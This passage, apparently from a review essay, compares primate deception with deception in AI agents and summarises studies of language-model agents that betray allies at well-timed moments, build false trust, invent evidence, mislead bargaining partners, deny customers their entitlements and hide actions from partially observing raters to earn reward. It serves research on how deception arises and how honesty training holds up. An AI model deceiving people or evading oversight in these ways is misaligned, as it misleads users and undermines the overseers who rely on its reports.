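Finally, the researchers tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the others had become too weak to retaliate effectively. Because the others punished betrayal, it honoured 99.8% of its contracts with one negotiation procedure and 99.7% with the other. Its few well-timed betrayals let it win only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than the sanctioning agents.

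This agent's betrayals came late. With the first procedure, they came on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. The end of the game works like a reset because it limits how long the other players can retaliate. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. A primate seldom knows which encounter with a companion will be the last, so it has no equally safe moment for betrayal.

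Researchers wrote the sanctions into the agents and kept the underlying policies fixed, so the sanctions did not emerge from training. Sanctioning also hurts the agents that do it when many others break their contracts, and Kramár and colleagues found that a sanctioning population was only close to stable. If the agents had kept learning, some might have stopped punishing.

### Memory doesn't guarantee reciprocity

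In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) tested whether conditional helping would evolve by itself if robots could remember past help. Pairs of simulated robots foraged together, and sometimes one got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster by coming close and waiting, but lost foraging time. One input to each robot's network gave the fraction of past occasions on which its partner had helped.

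In ten simulations of 2,000 generations with unrelated partners, the robots rarely helped, and past help did not affect whether they helped. Robots paired with their own clones did evolve to help, even without a memory. The researchers then bred reciprocating robots by rewarding conditional helping directly. These robots did better than selfish ones once they were common enough. When the researchers kept adding about one reciprocating robot per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity lasted in all 15 simulations.

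Reciprocity was therefore possible and beneficial, but evolution could not produce it in small steps. Turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 mutations, and robots with only part of the behaviour did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to forage. Starting with robots that always helped did not work either, because helping declined before it could become conditional.

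Reinforcement learning probably faces a similar obstacle, since it also improves behaviour in small steps. If so, adding memory to a training environment may not produce conditional cooperators, and without them agents have no reason to fake a good record.

### Agents that carry notes between games

Language models can carry written notes from one game to the next without changes to their weights. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, in which a few "evil" players secretly sabotage the other players' missions. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and the agents wrote observations about one another to use in later games.

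The agents formed reputations and acted on them. In the last 30 games, the two players whom the notes had praised most got 150 places on mission teams, compared with 103 for the two praised least. This correlation among four players in one series is weak evidence that praise led to the extra places. The agents also became wary of relying on reputation. One warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", because the program assigned roles at random each time. A bad reputation could hardly deter deceit either, since any player could be assigned an evil role and would then have to deceive the others to win.

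Evil players also built trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games in which the model had a medium or high reasoning setting, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games with a low setting. The tactic doesn't require notes carried from game to game, because a few encounters before the reset are enough for a player to gain false trust.

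In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, some agents received a record of how well their neighbours' declarations had matched their later actions. Groups used up less of the shared resource when they had these records, and also when they knew how much of it was left. The study reports that agents lied less when they knew how much was left, which suggests that better information can reduce lying even without a threat to the liar's reputation.

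How much a record deters lying also depends on how others judge it. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, helping is good and refusing to help is bad. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contrasts this with rules under which the judgment also depends on the other party's reputation, so helping a defector can count as bad. In a test from *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the players in a three-player game. Both models mostly approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection regardless of the players' reputations, much as under image scoring. Under such a rule, an agent that refuses to help a known liar damages its own reputation, which discourages others from punishing liars.

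### When the record is always true

Most of these experiments gave the agents an accurate record. The program measured how much each agent had cleaned in Cleanup, counted past help for the robots and revealed the roles after every game of Avalon. In Diplomacy, everyone could see whether a player had made the agreed move. In McNally and Jackson's terms, *q* was close to zero, so hiding past cheating would not have been worth the effort. Primates see only part of what their companions do, so experiments with perfect records probably exaggerate how honest agents would become if they had the memories of primates.

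In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated a population in which cheats could pass as cooperators. In each round, five players could contribute to a common fund, which the program tripled and divided equally among them. Deceivers contributed nothing but looked like contributors, so they took their share without being punished by players that punished only open free-riders. Only "interrogators" could expose them, and each investigation reduced the interrogator's earnings. Players tended to copy strategies that earned more than their own. Cooperation could recover when some players investigated and punished both open free-riding and deception, case by case.

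## Agents that start as language models

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and had to discover every signal, true or false. Many newer agents start as language models, networks trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing. That writing includes alibis, confidence tricks, poker manuals and detective stories, so a language model has learned about both lying and catching liars before it meets an opponent. When such an agent deceives a rival, the deception may come entirely from this earlier training and not from competition between the agents.

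When a language model serves as an agent's policy, the program describes the agent's situation in words, and the model gives a probability for each possible next word. The agent's messages and moves are both strings of words. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from the probabilities the model learned from human text during pretraining. A network that chose at random from 50,000 words would produce one particular ten-word lie about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, while a pretrained model playing a murderer can produce a plausible alibi on its first attempt. This difference alone should make deception more common in pretrained agents, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent already does.

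If Byrne is right, baboons inherit the ability to learn deceptive tricks quickly, but not the tricks. A language model starts with the tricks, which it gets from humans, a species that had already evolved to use them. Its lies may well go back to social competition, as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis implies, but that competition took place among human ancestors, so the lies aren't a second, independent case of competition leading to deception.

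### Lies without any training in the game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents with no training in the game misstated their next move in 44% of declarations without permission to lie and 65% with it. Almost all of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. These figures include every mismatch between what an agent announced and what it did a turn later, even if the agent had only changed its plan, so the true rate of lying is probably lower.

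Bargaining agents also mislead one another without training. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit (the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept). Another language model rated how honest the better-informed agent had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements.

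This dishonesty didn't get them better prices. The less-informed agent took 58 to 70% of the gain from trade, although game theory predicts that the informed one would do better. Less-informed agents often opened with extreme offers, while informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. A monkey would presumably drop a trick that gained it nothing, but these models may mislead simply because bargainers in human writing do.

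*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* found a similar pattern in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden "impostors" kill crewmates, who try to identify them and vote them out. The impostors mostly gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

Other results suggest that the models have real skill at deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a language model read transcripts of the game Mafia and tried to name the secret killers. It had more trouble with 35 games between language models than with games between people. Human players might be harder to fool than this detector.

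Language-model agents seem to need more help detecting lies than telling them. In a contest described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), one team gave its Mafia agent better-organised observations, a scheme for reasoning about beliefs and intentions, and tips drawn from practice games. The agent's win rate rose from 16% to 60% when it played a villager, who doesn't know who the killers are. As a killer, it won 88 to 96% of games throughout. It had little room to improve in that role, though, and killers start with more information.

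*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) measured how well 18 language models deceive and detect deception in a game. The models received only the rules, with no examples of deception, and played 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. Each model got one rating for its results as an impostor and another for its results as a crewmate. Models previously trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks were much better impostors than the rest, but not better crewmates. The models also differed in size and age, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause. An impostor can also win by killing efficiently, so the impostor rating measures more than deceit.

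Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also recorded the internal activity of one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, while it answered factual questions, sometimes with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. They trained a simple classifier on these recordings to tell the two cases apart. The classifier picked out deceptive behaviour in Among Us with a score above 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. The model therefore seems to have a general representation of dishonesty that it did not acquire in the game. But nearly all the moves counted as deceptive were made by impostors, so the classifier may partly have detected that the player was an impostor.

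### What training might add

Suppose a language model trains against rivals and afterwards lies in half of its games. Training may have drawn out a skill that the model had but wasn't using, made an existing habit more frequent, or built a skill that the model lacked. To tell these apart, a researcher also has to test the original model, with and without an instruction to lie.

| What training did | Original model, no instruction to lie | Original model, told to lie | Trained model, no instruction to lie |
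|---|---|---|---|
| Drew out a skill | Almost never lies | Lies well | Lies, about as well as the original did when told to |
| Raised the frequency | Sometimes lies | Lies well | Lies more often, but about as well |
| Built a skill | Lies badly, if at all | Lies badly | Deceives listeners whom the original could not |

All the tests need to use the same listeners, because a liar can look more skilled when its listeners are easier to fool. They also need to establish that the model knows the truth. A language model may say something false by mistake, whereas nobody suspects that the baboon that stared across the valley mistakenly thought it saw a predator.

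Comparing a model before and after training can show that it changed, but not that competition caused the change. To test that, a researcher needs to train two copies of the original model. One trains against rivals that are also learning, and the other trains for just as long on the same task without a rival. If both copies become equally deceptive, the cause is the reward or the extra practice. The researcher should also test the original on both versions of the task before training, in case a rival in the prompt is enough to make it lie. None of the studies below makes the whole comparison, but several make part of it.

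### The same model before and after training

The largest and most recent reported rise in deception is in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026). In that study, pretrained models already deceived in some tasks, and reinforcement learning for task success drove the rate to nearly 100%. The paper's explanation is that human raters seldom see everything an agent has done, so agents earn reward by hiding some of it. Poor oversight could produce such a rise without any competition between agents.

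Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied agents whose interests did conflict. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to maximise its own bargaining profit as buyer, as seller or in both roles at once, and compared it with the untrained model. Honesty did not affect the reward. Across several training set-ups, the trained agents were stronger bargainers but less honest. When buyer and seller learned together, they became more aggressive instead of settling on an even split, which favoured the seller and left the pair with less in total than untrained agents earned.

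This experiment is good evidence that training for profit can increase deception. Untrained models already mislead in this game, so the training probably strengthened an existing tendency. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of competition, because every version involved conflict. Even when only one side learned, its opponent sought a different price.

The agents in *Evolving Deception* changed their written instructions instead of their weights. Each agent bid for a contract against a rival, reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy once. The table shows averages across the six models, none of which had been told whether deception was allowed.

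| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Turns containing a deceptive claim | 48% | 63% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The number of deceptive claims rose by only about a tenth, while wins rose sixfold. Either the agents told better lies or they improved at ordinary persuasion, and these measures don't show which. Because the weights stayed the same, the original model could already have carried out any new tactic if given suitable instructions.

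Some agents in the study received guidance to favour honesty when they revised their strategies. One of them, running on Google's Gemini, then won every bid, so deception was not necessary for success. But under this guidance, Gemini and another model, Kimi, made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, more than the agents without it. The study interprets this figure as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the guidance concentrated the deception in fewer turns but did not reduce it.

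Competition for an audience had smaller and less consistent effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, simulated readers chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages containing misrepresentation or disinformation before and after training with the second method.

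| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, but the absolute changes are modest. The 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches across the 1,024 products tested. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular. When the researchers described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, disinformation in election messages didn't change on average.

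Some of these false statements may not be lies. In one example, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The experiment did not establish whether the model had the right figure and chose a more dramatic one. The competition also differed from competition among primates, because each message competed only with another draft by the same model.

### Practice at games

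Self-play can make a model better at a deception game without teaching it much about deception. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models against copies of themselves on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game. They then tested the models on games not used in training, including Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

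| Training | Win rate in Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 49.6% |
| Ordinary instruction training, no self-play | 75.5% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Self-play on poker | 81.6% |
| Self-play on trading | 82.8% |
| Self-play on all three | 84.0% |

Both players in tic-tac-toe see the whole board, so they have nothing to lie about. Yet training on tic-tac-toe alone added 30 percentage points, compared with 34 for training on all three games. Much of the gain probably came from learning how to take part in a game at all. In Pig Dice, where players roll dice and decide when to stop, the pretrained model won 0.2% of the time and every trained version won more than 97%.

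Practice with hidden information may still have helped. When models trained on different games played Truth and Deception against one another, the trading specialist won 55.8% of its games and the tic-tac-toe specialist 48.7%. The poker specialist did worst, at 45.4%, although poker was the game that involved bluffing. Win rates also don't measure how often a player lied, so Liu and colleagues can't show whether self-play made the models more deceptive or just more competent.

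The best evidence for a new kind of deception comes from agents that were supposed to tell the truth. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play Among Us, in games of four crewmates and one impostor. During discussions, the program repeatedly asked the crewmates whom they would vote for. A crewmate earned reward if its message made the other crewmates more confident that the true impostor was the impostor, and an impostor earned reward if its message made the crewmates less confident of this. The designers therefore rewarded impostors directly for misleading. They also used the impostor's true identity to train the crewmates' guesses, help that no primate gets.

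Before training, crewmates won fewer than 20% of games. After several rounds of the two sides training against each other, they won between 51 and 56%. Trained impostors deflected blame by accusing a crewmate in the same style that crewmates used. Untrained impostors also did this when they faced strong crewmates, but less. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the untrained model was copying earlier messages in the discussion. Training seems to have made a tactic more common that the model could already pick up from the discussion, although the evidence is the researchers' reading of the discussions rather than a count.

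The trained crewmates often made up evidence. Their reward depended on whether a message moved the others towards the right suspect, so an invented clue earned as much as an equally convincing real one. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, untrained crewmates almost never lied. Training may therefore have taught crewmates to give false evidence when they would otherwise have been honest. But the two studies used very different models, and Sarkar and colleagues' model already invented details about the game before training, so the reward may only have selected the inventions that worked.

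### Training for honesty

Companies also train language models to be honest and harmless, usually before the models play any game. The designers of this training are not competing with the model, and they can apply it before the model has anything to gain from a lie. Primates have no equivalent. Rhesus monkeys may attack a companion that they catch with food it did not announce, but the attackers are rivals who want the food.

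*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested how well such training works when an employer benefits from a lie. Each of 18 models acted as a customer-service agent in 112 cases. In 64 of these cases, written rules entitled the customer to something the company would prefer not to give, such as a refund to a card. Before the conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the rules required, and the researchers counted lies only if it answered correctly. The model then received a business goal that did not mention lying, an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement, or neither.

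Some models rarely lied when given only the business goal, while others lied in several kinds of situations. Explicitly instructing them to lie made most of them do so much more often. A model that lies when instructed but rarely otherwise still has the skill, so honesty training seems to affect how often models lie more than it affects their ability to lie.

The researchers also trained models further on these cases. Rewarding honesty significantly reduced lying, but no reward that favoured the business increased it by more than chance could explain. Grading models on deception made their lies more successful in conversations without a business goal, but did not make them lie more often in conversations with one. Skill at deception and how often models deceive can therefore change separately, although the estimates of success rest on relatively few lies.

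This seems to contradict the bargaining experiment, in which training for profit made agents less honest. A simple model shows how both results could be right. If a lie earns *g* more than honesty on average, the equation used earlier for the feint says that the probability of lying, *q*, changes at the rate *q*(1 − *q*)*g*. While *g* stays constant, this means that

$$\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}=\ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}+g\,t$$

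where *q*₀ is the probability before training in the game and *t* is the amount of training. Honesty training lowers *q*₀, but the last term keeps growing as long as lies are profitable. In this model, honesty training only delays the lying.

Researchers can limit the last term by penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues needed this penalty to keep their agents speaking English, while Liu and colleagues used none. With a penalty of strength λ, the *gt* term in the best policy becomes *g*/λ, which does not grow. If *g* is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, a model that lied 10% of the time before training will end up lying 94% of the time, and one that lied 0.1% of the time will end up lying 13% of the time. Honesty training therefore has a lasting effect when the penalty is used, though even the more honest model ends up lying 130 times as often as before.

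The result depends on how much an agent gains from a lie (*g*), how long training lasts and how closely the original model constrains training. The customers in the service cases could look up the rules, which would make *g* small or negative for many lies. *g* is large when raters seldom see what an agent did. Differences in these three factors may account for much of the disagreement between the studies, but nobody has varied them within one experiment.

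Models can also lose their trained honesty without being rewarded for lying. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models became dishonest when as little as 1% of the examples in later training were harmful. Any reluctance to deceive that evolution may have given primates is presumably harder to remove, because a few bad experiences don't change an animal's genes.

On present evidence, training for reward usually overrides honesty training when lies reliably help and go undetected, but honesty training can keep agents honest when lies gain little or listeners can check them. In either case, the agents' skill at lying comes from pretraining. An honesty-trained agent may therefore lie less often than a primate under the same pressure, but more skilfully. Its rare lies could also work unusually well, because listeners who mostly hear the truth from it have good reason to believe what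 it says.
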